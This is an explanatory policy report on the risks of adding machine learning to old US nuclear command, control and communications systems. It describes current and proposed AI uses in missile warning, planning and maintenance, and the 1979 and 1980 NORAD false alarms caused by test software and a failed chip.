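# Risks of Adding Machine Learning to Aging Nuclear Command and Control Systems

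## What is nuclear command and control, and which parts of it are old?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, computers, links, command posts and procedures through which a country's leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state has some version of it. The American version is the best documented, because Congress debates its funding in public and auditors, think tanks and journalists write about it. But it is a weak guide to the Russian or Chinese system, because states do some things differently. British prime ministers, for example, leave letters telling submarine captains what to do if they lose all contact with home, while Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, finds no public evidence of an American equivalent.

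The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a periodic statement of nuclear policy, gives NC3 five essential functions:

- detection, warning and attack characterization, which means noticing a launch, alerting leaders and working out what is coming;
- adaptive nuclear planning, or fitting prepared war plans to the crisis at hand;
- decision-making conferencing, which puts the President in touch with commanders and advisers;
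- receiving and executing presidential orders;
- enabling the management and direction of forces, so that weapons and crews stay ready and under control.

The same requirement applies to all of these. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, calls it "always/never." Crews must always be able to carry out a launch the President orders, whatever the conditions, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority. These demands can conflict. For example, a lock that keeps a weapon from arming without a code helps prevent unauthorized use, but it also keeps crews from using the weapon as ordered if the code cannot reach them.

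### One warning, step by step

If a country fired long-range missiles at the United States, the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System would detect the heat of the rocket engines within minutes of liftoff. The engines burn only for the first minutes of flight. The missiles then coast through space, and large ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom follow each object along its path. A track is a series of readings that the system treats as one moving object.

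The next step is to assess whether an attack on North America or on US assets or allies is under way. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system does this by combining the satellite and radar reports with data from sensors that detect nuclear explosions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Early-warning software uses fixed rules to identify a launch and its trajectory, then passes them to human operators for validation, according to Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025). During the Cold War, the United States also gave the job of judging a warning to the US-Canadian command NORAD and the job of firing the weapons to Strategic Air Command. Hays describes that split as a guard against automatic or accidental launch.

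If the warning appears valid, officers convene a series of conferences over secure lines, each of which follows a script. In the first conferences, participants examine the warning data. As the evidence grows stronger, they coordinate the response in a missile attack conference, then oversee the sending of orders in a final conference. The participants are the President, the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command center and US Strategic Command, which now runs the nuclear forces.

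Only the President can order nuclear use. The President proves their identity with codes from a card kept close at hand and chooses a strike option. The Pentagon's command center turns the choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and sends it by several routes at once, including satellite links and aircraft that can transmit to submerged submarines. Crews work in pairs to confirm that the message is genuine before they act on it. Bombers can still turn back after takeoff, but a land-based missile can't be recalled once it is launched.

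Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes, and at only minutes for some submarine-launched or regional missiles. Cortino and Murphy also put an intercontinental missile's flight time at under 30 minutes. The President must have much less than half an hour to decide, because these times cover the whole sequence. Detection takes up the first minutes, radars can't confirm anything until the missiles come into view, and the order takes time to reach the crews, who then have to check it.

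How much this time limit matters depends on US launch policy, which the government keeps deliberately vague. The United States might launch once it has unambiguous warning, wait for the first nuclear detonations, or ride out the whole attack and then respond. Hays reports that US operational plans contain elements of all three. The choice matters for warning software because only a leader willing to launch before the first detonation relies on missile sensors alone.

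### The two-sensor rule

The main protection against a mistaken warning is dual phenomenology, or the two-sensor rule. The warning system looks for confirmation from "two independent information sources using different physical principles," in Defense Department wording that the Congressional Research Service quotes. An infrared satellite measures heat, while a radar measures radio waves that bounce back from an object. A heat source that is not a missile may trigger a satellite detection, but the radar should find nothing to track.

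Suppose each sensor raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will raise one on the same day only once in a million days. Suppose also that each sensor detects 99 of every 100 real missiles. A system that requires both sensors to agree will confirm only about 98. The rule therefore makes false alarms far rarer and missed attacks somewhat more common, and most people would accept that tradeoff for a decision of this kind.

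The calculation holds only if the two sources are independent. When the same computer or program handles both streams of data, one fault there can produce a false picture that both sources appear to confirm. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It happened in 1979, when a training tape caused a false alarm, and in 1980, when a failed computer chip did. This is also why the placement of new software matters so much. If a program examines only infrared data, the radar can still be used to check for its mistakes, but if it merges infrared and radar data, no second sensor is left to check the result.

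The rule allows some steps before the radar reports. Hays suggests that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the President. The radar adds confidence in what the President is then told.

### What "old" means

These functions are spread across many separate ground, space and airborne systems. The Congressional Research Service cites one estimate of 250 but attributes it only to "some," so the figure is best treated as rough. Cortino and Murphy describe the overall system as a patchwork that grew over decades without a single design, and they date its last significant upgrade to the 1980s.

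The most famous old part is the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, or SACCS, which carries emergency action messages to the nuclear forces. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, included it in a survey of outdated federal computing, *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016). GAO traced SACCS back to 1963 and found it running on an IBM Series/1 computer, with 8-inch floppy disks for storage. IBM introduced that computer in 1976, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) reported, so parts of the system dated from different times. A Pentagon spokeswoman said SACCS remained in use because "it still works." An Air Force news item by Oakes, *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home*, supports her explanation, reporting that the IBM core had run without interruption in the same spot for more than 40 years.

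Spare parts for SACCS were hard to find because manufacturers no longer made them. The software is also a problem. The auditors found that SACCS's programs were written in assembly language, a low-level code that runs fast but is hard to write and maintain. Such code typically works only on the make of computer it was written for, so a new computer usually requires new software.

The old equipment also depends on experienced repairers. *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system* draws on Insinna's 2019 interviews with the unit in Nebraska that keeps SACCS running. Technicians there could not simply replace a broken circuit board, so they repaired it under a microscope, sometimes spending hours replacing a single copper wire. The Air Force had hired civilians for this work, some with more than a decade of experience, because airmen would have needed years of training to match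 them. The young airmen who diagnosed the faults had mostly trained on modern networks. If the experienced repairers leave, a machine that works well today could become impossible to fix.

The Air Force replaced the floppy disks with solid-state storage in June 2019, as a spokesman for Air Force Global Strike Command confirmed in press coverage excerpted on the site beSpacific. Officials had told GAO that they would replace the disks by the end of fiscal year 2017, about 21 months earlier. They had also promised to replace SACCS entirely in fiscal year 2020, for $60 million, but after that year had begun, an Air Force officer told Insinna that the service was still seeking a successor. HigherGov's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications*, an undated commercial summary of budget papers, still lists the replacement as in development, though it is not strong evidence.

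Two things about this example are easy to get wrong. Old code is not necessarily frozen code: Air Force programmers were rewriting parts of SACCS in 2019, mostly the software that missile crews and other users see. And SACCS delivers messages. It does not judge whether an attack is real, so its floppy disks said nothing about the condition of the warning sensors. (Some of the officers who run it regard its age as protection against hackers, which is a separate argument.)

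The other parts of the system vary a good deal in age. The dates below come from the Congressional Research Service, Cortino and Murphy, Hays, and GAO.

| Part | Job in the sequence | In service since | Planned successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space-Based Infrared System | First detection of a launch | 2011 | Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared satellites |
| Early warning radars | Tracking missiles in flight | 1960s for the oldest sites | Upgrades to existing radars |
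| E-4B aircraft | Airborne command post for the President | 1970s | E-4C, in the mid to late 2030s |
| SACCS | Carrying orders to the forces | 1963 | A replacement system in development |
| Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites | Carrying orders by satellite | 2010 | Evolved Strategic SATCOM |
| E-6B aircraft | Relaying orders to submarines | 1989, in an earlier version | E-130J, in the late 2020s |

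Some parts of the system have gone untouched since the 1980s, but others are newer. The infrared satellites are younger than many of the computers in government offices. Even so, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent* reports that congressional appropriators already call them "legacy" and complain that the Pentagon has no clear plan for what happens after they wear out. Technicians can't reach a satellite to repair it, and its useful life is short.

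In April, Gebara (2026) testified to Congress for the Air Force about a comprehensive replacement program that extends from the missiles and bombers to the command and control architecture. The Congressional Budget Office expects sustaining and modernizing NC3 to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. The U.S. Department of Defense conceded in 2022 that most of its nuclear deterrent systems, which include the missiles, submarines and bombers, had outlived their original design life, and that little or no margin remained before their replacements must arrive. New software will therefore have to work alongside very old equipment for some years.

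### Machine learning and the outcomes at stake

In the rule-based warning software that Mishra and Reiner describe, a programmer writes down what counts as a missile, such as a certain amount of heat moving in a certain way. With machine learning, developers instead collect many past sensor readings, label each one "missile" or "not a missile," and let a training program adjust thousands or millions of numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The finished model gives each new reading a score, and someone has to choose the threshold score at which it reports a missile. Both kinds of software can produce false alarms, which are reports of a missile or an attack where there is none, and missed detections, which are real missiles that the system fails to report. In both, lowering the threshold catches more real missiles but causes more false alarms, and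 raising it does the reverse. Only a better model or better data can reduce both errors at once. A learned model is also harder to check because its rule was never written down, so people can't simply read it to find out how the model will handle a reading unlike any in its examples.

The possible effects of such errors depend on where in the sequence they occur. An accidental launch, meaning one that nobody with authority decided on, would begin near the end, among the links that carry orders and the locks and procedures that control the weapons. A warning sensor could be badly wrong without causing an accidental launch, as long as a person must decide whether to launch.

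A launch on false warning is an authorized launch by leaders who wrongly believe they are under attack. The codes are genuine and the crews carry out their orders correctly. Because the President gave the order, the launch does not violate the "always/never" requirement. A system could therefore meet that requirement and still start a nuclear war by mistake. False alarms can lead to such a launch. Missed detections mostly threaten the "always" half of the requirement, because a President who learns of a real attack late, or not at all, may be unable to respond.

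Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows more violent although neither side intended it, and it can happen without any malfunction. Hays points to the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, which carry nuclear orders but are used mostly for conventional military traffic. An enemy who attacked them to disrupt a conventional campaign would also cut a nuclear link. According to the Congressional Research Service, US defense officials have said that they would regard an attack on NC3 as highly escalatory. In the middle of a war, they would have little time to work out whether the enemy had meant to disrupt the conventional campaign or cut the nuclear link.

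## Where is machine learning being added, and for what purpose?

The overlap between nuclear and conventional systems also makes it hard to say how much machine learning has been added to NC3. The clearest American examples are outside NC3 or at its margins, in missile defense, intelligence and conventional command, though outputs from these systems could still reach the people who assess nuclear warnings. For NC3 itself, most of the public evidence consists of speeches, requests to companies and job advertisements.

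Parts of NC3 have long been automated. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing US early-warning systems as semi-automated. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) lists four jobs that software already does: combining sensor data to characterize a threat, tracking which forces are ready, presenting options to commanders, and composing an emergency action message once a person has made the decision. Programmers can write rules for all four jobs, so an "automated" part of NC3 does not necessarily contain a learned model.

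The table sorts the publicly known American uses by how close they are to a launch decision. The last column matters most because it distinguishes fielded systems, which crews already work with, from requests for information, which commit the government to nothing.

| Use | Who runs or wants it | Output | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Live components in warning and command** | | | |
| Object classification for early warning radars | Missile Defense Agency | Labels for objects in flight | Version 1.0 fielded; the learned part may be newer |
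| FORGE processing software | Space Force | Missile warning and tracking messages | Fielded; no public sign of machine learning |
| Planning and decision support | Strategic Command | Options, force status, intelligence summaries | In development in 2024 |
| Routing of orders | An Air Force general's proposal | The path a message takes | Aim only |
| **Systems beside NC3** | | | |
| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Defense Innovation Unit | Alerts with confidence scores | Request for proposals, September 2026 |
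| Rhombus Power's forecasting platform | Air Force | Predictions of other states' actions | Contract |
| **Offline tools** | | | |
| Minuteman III data interface | Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center | Search results and charts | Market research, 2026 |
| Missile supply-chain analysis | Air Force | Forecasts of parts shortages | Contract, 2026 |
| Cyber defense of NC3 | Defense Department | Not public | Work under way |

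### Warning sensors and their software

The best candidate for a machine learning component in live use is Advanced Object Classification, a software package for the five large early warning radars. In the middle of its flight, a long-range missile may have released a warhead, burned-out parts and decoys, and the radar has to work out which is which. According to a Missile Defense Agency notice to companies, reposted by the public contract listing site BidNet Direct, the package contains 37 algorithms and "uses machine learning to improve overall classification results," with no change to the radar hardware.

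The Missile Defense Agency had already fielded version 1.0 and was doing market research for version 1.1, with replies due in October 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification*. Neither the notice nor the news report makes clear whether the machine-learning component is already in version 1.0 or only planned for version 1.1. The program therefore doesn't prove that US warning radars already run machine learning, though they may well do so.

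It is also uncertain whether the labels play any part in nuclear warning. The agency wants them for missile defense, to help interceptors pick out the warhead, and its notice ties the software to the fire control of the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system. A mistake there could waste an interceptor on a decoy or let a warhead through. But *Missile warning radars see modern equipment installed*, an Air Force news item by Newell, gives the radars' primary mission as both missile warning and missile defense. If warning crews see the same labels, a mistake could also change how many warheads leaders believe are coming.

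For version 1.1, the agency requires a classification database that its own staff can reconfigure without recompiling the software or going back to the developer for updates or assessments. This would let staff respond quickly to a new type of missile, but they could also change what the software reports without the developer reviewing the result.

The Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution program, or FORGE, is the Space Force's new ground system for data from the infrared warning satellites. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, announced that operators had accepted the program's processing software, which the company SciTec built to run on a framework developed with Raytheon. The 11th Space Warning Squadron uses the software, and an intelligence squadron has its own workstation. The software's messages serve missile warning, missile defense and intelligence,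 so it is very near the start of the sequence that could end with the President.

The public record does not show that FORGE, the new warning software, uses machine learning. Nothing in the announcement suggests it, and the improvements that officers describe there (better sensor processing, longer tracking and faster detection) could all come from conventional signal processing. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the supplier, SciTec, and its new owner, Firefly Aerospace, advertise "AI-enabled systems" for the Golden Dome missile shield. That raises the suspicion that FORGE uses machine learning too, but an advertisement for one program is poor evidence about another. The Space Force has also worked on a machine learning filter for false tracks, so machine learning may reach warning crews another way.

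### Planning options and carrying orders

US Strategic Command has said openly that it wants AI but has been fairly vague about which AI tools it already has. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex, time-sensitive situations (Trevithick, 2025, *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*). In the same speech, he said that AI would enhance decisions but must never make them.

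A month later Cotton gave the example of a President telling the commander what he wants done. Cotton said he would rather promise options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He said AI could help with planning, with intelligence products and with knowing the status of his forces, but he ruled out anything like the computer in *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a military machine nearly starts a nuclear war. The command's written statement to the Senate in March 2025 put more emphasis on AI. Saltini and her colleagues note that it was the first such statement to give NC3 and AI their own section, and that it called AI "central" to modernizing the system.

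Cotton's example probably describes a crisis or a war in which the President asks for something outside the prepared plans, since nobody has a couple of hours for planning once missiles are in flight. A tool that cut the work to minutes might eventually make custom planning possible during an attack too. The President would still decide, but among options that software had helped to draft and rank, and with little time to ask what it had left out. How much that matters depends on the tool's design, which is not public.

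Cotton raised a version of this problem himself. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* quotes him calling for research into cascading effects among AI models, unexpected behavior, and the "indirect integration" of AI into nuclear decisions. Indirect integration is the easiest to overlook, because an office can formally keep AI out of the nuclear chain while the chain takes in data that AI has sorted.

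Contractors have since been hiring. The New Republic found listings for a General Dynamics engineer who would use machine learning to simplify command and control at Strategic Command, and for a Lockheed Martin researcher to work on AI for nuclear deterrence at the command's Nebraska headquarters. Another company, DEFCON AI, wanted an expert to help build simulations of the command's planning and decisions. The article argues strongly against the trend, but the listings are evidence that the work has funding. They don't show whether any finished system exists or what it does.

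Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command made the proposal that would put AI closest to the weapons, at a conference in March 2025. He wanted AI to choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the President to the forces. He said that signals would travel in a hundred directions, some of them compromised, and that a human operator would not be able to tell which were safe. Neuman was describing a future network, and Trevithick's account of the panel mentions no program to build it.

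Such a router would not write the order, and crews would still check that the message was genuine. Its most likely failure is therefore a late or lost order, which threatens the "always" half of the always/never requirement. Neuman also said that AI is only as good as its data and that a human must stay in the loop to make sure the transmitted data is right. But an operator who can't judge the paths probably wouldn't notice that the machine had chosen a bad one.

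### Systems beside NC3

The most detailed public specification is for a project outside the formal nuclear system. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to propose a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine." According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the software would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. It should display results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two.

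The software would mainly produce alerts, each with a confidence score. Some users would keep an analyst in the loop to act on each alert. Others would put a human on the loop to supervise a process that runs unless someone stops it. The unit also asked for fully "automated workflows." The software would need interfaces for other machines as well as screens for people, so that it could drive automated command and control directly.

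The unit asked for "significant" improvements in speed and accuracy over existing systems. Saving a few seconds of processing would add little to the President's time to decide in a nuclear attack, but it matters more for conventional missile defense, where operators must decide within moments which interceptor to fire. Peck reports no equivalent figure for false alarms.

The engine would probably receive data already processed by other software, along with any errors that software had introduced. The required data rates suggest this. The normal load would be 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, roughly one compressed high-definition video stream, with bursts of up to five gigabytes. Raw data from a network of radars and satellites would be far larger.

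Peck's account doesn't assign the engine to nuclear warning, but nuclear warning crews would obviously be interested in an alert about incoming missiles. Someone who sees a radar report and a fused alert might count them as two confirmations, even though the alert already includes the radar report. That would defeat the two-sensor rule without anyone having decided to drop it. Saltini and her colleagues expect nuclear warning systems to use AI-driven fusion too, and think it will reduce false positives and speed up confirmation. Fusion would carry the same risk there unless crews could also see each sensor's data separately.

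Golden Dome, the planned shield of satellites and interceptors, would extend the same approach across the country's missile defenses. Senior military leaders see a key role for AI in its command and control, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. The New Republic reports an expected cost of $185 billion, with a first capability due in 2028 and the full system in 2035. The Space Force also wants AI to help with battle management in space, which means directing satellites and other forces during a conflict. *Space Force eyes space battle management using artificial intelligence and cyber security*, a Military & Aerospace Electronics article about another call for proposals, describes a toolkit that would supply real-time status, warnings and orders.

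Machine learning is further along in intelligence forecasting. The New Republic reports that the Air Force has given Rhombus Power a $200 million contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. One of the company's products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 percent, proved accurate. That figure is nearly useless without knowing what the predictions were about, because routine events are easy to predict and the events that matter here are rare. Company officials said that Rhombus had identified activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear escalation, and had helped calm a flare-up with India. If that is accurate, software well outside any nuclear command system made a nuclear misjudgment less likely, though a wrong reading of the same bases could have made one more likely.

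### Offline tools

In July 2026 the Air Force asked industry about an AI agent to help maintain its Minuteman III missiles, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026). It keeps 400 of these missiles ready to launch, and must do so for longer than planned because their replacement, Sentinel, is years late. The maintenance records sit in about 60 disconnected systems, some of them local hard drives, so staff spend many hours compiling them by hand to answer questions such as when a part will need replacing. The agent could gather design drawings, maintenance data and other records into a single interface. Earlier attempts to build a central system failed.

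The tool would start with controlled unclassified information and might later take in secret data. The Air Force described no role for it in launching or operating the missiles. The tool is also far from being built. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *MMIII Data Aggregation and Visualization Request for Information (RFI)* is market research with no funding attached, and companies had until October 8 to reply.

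Air, a company formerly named Govini, has a separate $31 million contract to look for gaps in the supply chains that support the missiles. At the March 2025 conference, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force described a similar aim for command and control: using past data to predict when equipment will need maintenance, before it fails.

These uses are the least worrying on the list and arguably the most helpful for a force this old. A wrong answer about a worn part might lead technicians to replace a good component or leave a bad one in place. That could make a missile or a link less reliable, but it would not create a false warning of an attack. The benefit depends on people checking the tool's answers against the original records, which is easier during a week of maintenance than during a warning.

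Cyber defense is harder to classify as an offline tool or a live component. Rose mentioned it as a possible use of AI, and in June 2026 *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) cited NC3 cybersecurity as an area where work was continuing. Software that studies logs and reports to a technician is an offline tool, but it becomes a live component if it can block traffic on its own, because a false alarm about an intruder might then cut a link that carries orders. Public accounts are not detailed enough to show which kind is being developed.

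### Is nuclear AI a priority?

Scharre and Depp judge that, at least for now, integrating AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. The Pentagon has already used AI in war, most notably to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran.

Saltini and her colleagues sound more certain, writing in July 2025 that it was "highly likely" that advanced AI was already being integrated into NC3. Some of their evidence is weak. They point to OpenAI's agreement with three national laboratories, under which cleared researchers test its models on advanced research, and to Anthropic's classified work with the National Nuclear Security Administration to evaluate what its model can do in the nuclear domain. But the laboratories design and maintain warheads rather than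 run warning centers. Their primer also predicts that a new Navy data link will probably include AI, while acknowledging that the manufacturer never mentions it. Cotton's statement that his command was developing tools is better evidence than either.

Both judgments can be correct if the work is real but small. The requests that followed in the summer and autumn of 2026 fit Scharre and Depp's description fairly well, since one concerns maintenance records and the other a general picture of missile and space threats. But the low priority of nuclear AI is only limited reassurance, because nuclear commanders also draw on conventional sensors and intelligence. Changes to those systems could alter what NC3 operators see even if the Pentagon left NC3 itself alone for years.

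### Russia, China, Britain and France

Russia has the most famous automated nuclear system, which often comes up in discussions of AI. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, nicknamed the "dead hand," in the 1980s so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. According to the usual account, which comes largely from former Soviet officers, leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. It would then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as shock waves and radiation, and check whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the command, authority would pass to a small crew in a protected bunker. The crew could launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to the surviving forces.

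Engineers could specify every step in that account in advance as a fixed condition, without machine learning. Perimeter is automated, but on this account people still take the last step. The danger is that its fixed rules could fail in a situation its designers did not foresee. A Russian commander said publicly in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Russia may since have added machine learning to it, or to its warning radars and satellites, but there is no solid public evidence that it has.

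Public material on China mostly discusses what it could easily do. Saltini and her colleagues describe its NC3 as simpler than the American or Russian systems and free of Cold War hardware, which would let it adopt new technology quickly. Their description relies on a 2019 overview, and China has expanded its nuclear forces considerably since then. In November 2024, China agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. That pledge does not rule out using machine learning in warning or planning.

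Britain and France have made similar pledges. They publish very little about the software in their command systems, and neither has announced a machine learning program for nuclear warning or launch communications. Britain has an indirect connection through the early warning radar on its territory, which may have received the Missile Defense Agency's object classification software. The agency's notice does not list the sites that received it.

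## What went wrong when missile warning computers were replaced before?

Declassified memos and audits describe in detail how the United States struggled to replace the computers at the center of its missile warning system. The main case is the 427M program, an upgrade for NORAD's underground headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. The Air Force accepted the new system in September 1979. Over the next nine months, screens connected to it showed Soviet missile attacks on four days, although no sensor had detected one.

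The 427M system did not use machine learning, but its false alarms are still relevant. All four started in the equipment around the warning software, in either a test setup or a message link, and a machine learning component would need both of these too.

### Computers that NORAD had not wanted

When Cheyenne Mountain opened in 1966, officials already knew that its first computers would soon be inadequate. The upgrade to replace them had separate segments for communications, processing missile warnings and tracking objects in orbit. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the upgrade grew to 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions.

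In 1970 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Air Force told NORAD to use the standard computers and software of the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, which commands across the military were to share. NORAD had concluded that these would be inadequate for its mission, and GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981) found that NORAD was right.

The main difficulty was that the standard system was not designed for real-time work, and a warning computer has to process each message as it arrives, within a fixed and very short time. Programmers had to write extra, more complex routines to make the system respond fast enough, which cost NORAD nearly $3 million a year, about a quarter of its software spending. The machines were also too small, so NORAD had to postpone 49 missile warning requirements and track most of the roughly 4,000 objects in orbit with less accurate methods than it had planned.

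Eight contractors worked on the program under four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. NORAD's commander asked three times, without success, for the program office to be moved to Colorado. In 1977 an Air Force review group recommended a single contracting manager, but the division in Massachusetts that ran most of the contracts rejected the idea. That June, NORAD signed a contract with Ford Aerospace that in effect duplicated one the company already had with the Massachusetts division.

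NORAD estimated that a typical computer upgrade took 64 months, but 427M was heading for 155. The purchase took the usual 34 months, while converting the software took 69 months instead of 12. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators, blamed federal purchasing rules and complained that the military bought warning computers in the same way as payroll computers. GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused either the delays or the false alarms. The normal purchase time and long software conversion suggest that the imposed machines and divided management, rather than the purchasing rules, delayed 427M.

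The system was still two years short of its planned initial operating capability when the Air Force accepted it, so programmers were testing new software on the computers that handled live warnings. NORAD staff had seen the danger and asked for a separate test computer, but they did not get the money, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records.

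### November 9, 1979: a test on the live system

At 10:50 a.m. Eastern time, during a computer test, a simulated missile attack appeared on the live warning displays. As designed, the system automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, according to a posting by the National Security Archive.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House memo, forwarded an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, so they began the alert procedures for a mass raid. But Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command center also received data directly from some of the sensors, and in less than a minute officers there noticed that it did not match NORAD's display. The infrared satellites were working normally and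 showed no launches. The radars were also working, and they had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles that NORAD's display showed.

The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, the middle of the three levels then in use. Brown wrote that officers conclusively judged the warning false in under six minutes. *November 9, 1979*, an Air Force history page, reports that NORAD made its assessment after eight minutes. The times may differ only because officers reached their conclusion before NORAD formally declared it.

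By then ten fighters had taken off from bases in Oregon, Michigan and British Columbia. The President's airborne command post had also left Andrews Air Force Base without him. In Britain, the Royal Air Force ordered the crews of its standby Phantom jets to their cockpits, but staff diagnosed the fault before anyone climbed in, according to a letter from the Ministry of Defence (1979) to the Prime Minister's office.

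Accounts differ on whether US nuclear forces went on higher alert. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says US bombers and missiles went to full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no US nuclear force had raised its alert level. Brown was defending his own department, but his account is probably more accurate because he gave it in a top secret memo to the President within two weeks of the event.

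A scenario from a test of the 427M computers reached the live displays, and nobody worked out how. Newspapers simplified this, reporting that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

The Air Force first banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without coordination and warning. It then spent $16 million on a separate test center in Colorado Springs, a working copy of the live system where programmers could safely run even heavy stress tests. This was probably the best repair, because it did not depend on knowing the exact cause.

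### May and June 1980: a filler message that looked like an attack

The next false alarms came from filler messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to show that their lines were working. The filler had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A small computer called a multiplexer put the messages into their final form, and a 46-cent chip in it began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so "000" missiles could become "002" or "200."

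No program compared the outgoing message with the data it was supposed to contain. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they stayed clear while screens at other command posts showed an attack. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending to those posts.

On May 28, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, 9,000 appeared at the Pentagon's alternate command center. Nobody raised an alert, and NORAD began a technical investigation. The public did not learn of it until decades later.

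The alarm on June 3 lasted over half an hour. The timeline below combines Hart and Goldwater's account with two internal documents. *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980) is another memo from Brown to Carter, and *3/6 June False Indications* (National Security Archive) is a NORAD talking paper. The first false display appeared at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
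|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterward 200 |
| Under 2 | The command orders its alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | Its screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference, the lowest level |
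| 24 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command starts to launch its airborne command post |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The officers suspected an error almost from the start. Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch from satellites or radars. The numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were shown different attacks. At one point a display listed 220 missiles as already landed.

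Even so, the response continued for half an hour. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts were already convinced the data were false when the duty officer called the higher conference. The officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a threat assessment conference also set off a series of precautions. After NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, Pacific Command's aircraft took off and stayed in the air for several hours. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), the national security adviser, passed to the Pentagon, the President's airborne command post also taxied out for takeoff before an officer told its crew to hold.

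Brzezinski probably came close to waking the President that night. Robert Gates, a former White House aide, retells the story in his memoirs. Odom telephoned Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive connected this story with the 1979 alarm in its 2012 collection, but that alarm came in mid-morning. Kimball dates the calls to June 3, which fits the 3 a.m. timing.

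NORAD then installed a program to recognize the error if it came back. It also left the computers in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source. On the afternoon of June 6 the fault returned, and the new program failed to stop it. Displays showed 2,000 missiles at Strategic Air Command, 6 at the Pentagon and 2,020 at the alternate center. Crews started their engines again. This time the Pentagon convened only the lowest level of conference, and NORAD declared it had no confidence in the displays. The alert lasted 17 minutes.

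The repairs that followed were better. They included:

- switching to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software, which left NORAD without some of its displays for detailed attack assessment;
- changing the filler to an ordinary test message with no missile count in it;
- adding a check that the message NORAD sent matched the data that had gone into it;
- giving NORAD a display of its outgoing warnings, which its commander now had to release;
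- keeping a voice line permanently open between the command centers.

Until then, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. The Joint Chiefs also ordered commanders not to move forces in response to computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed them, according to a Pacific Command history in the National Security Archive.

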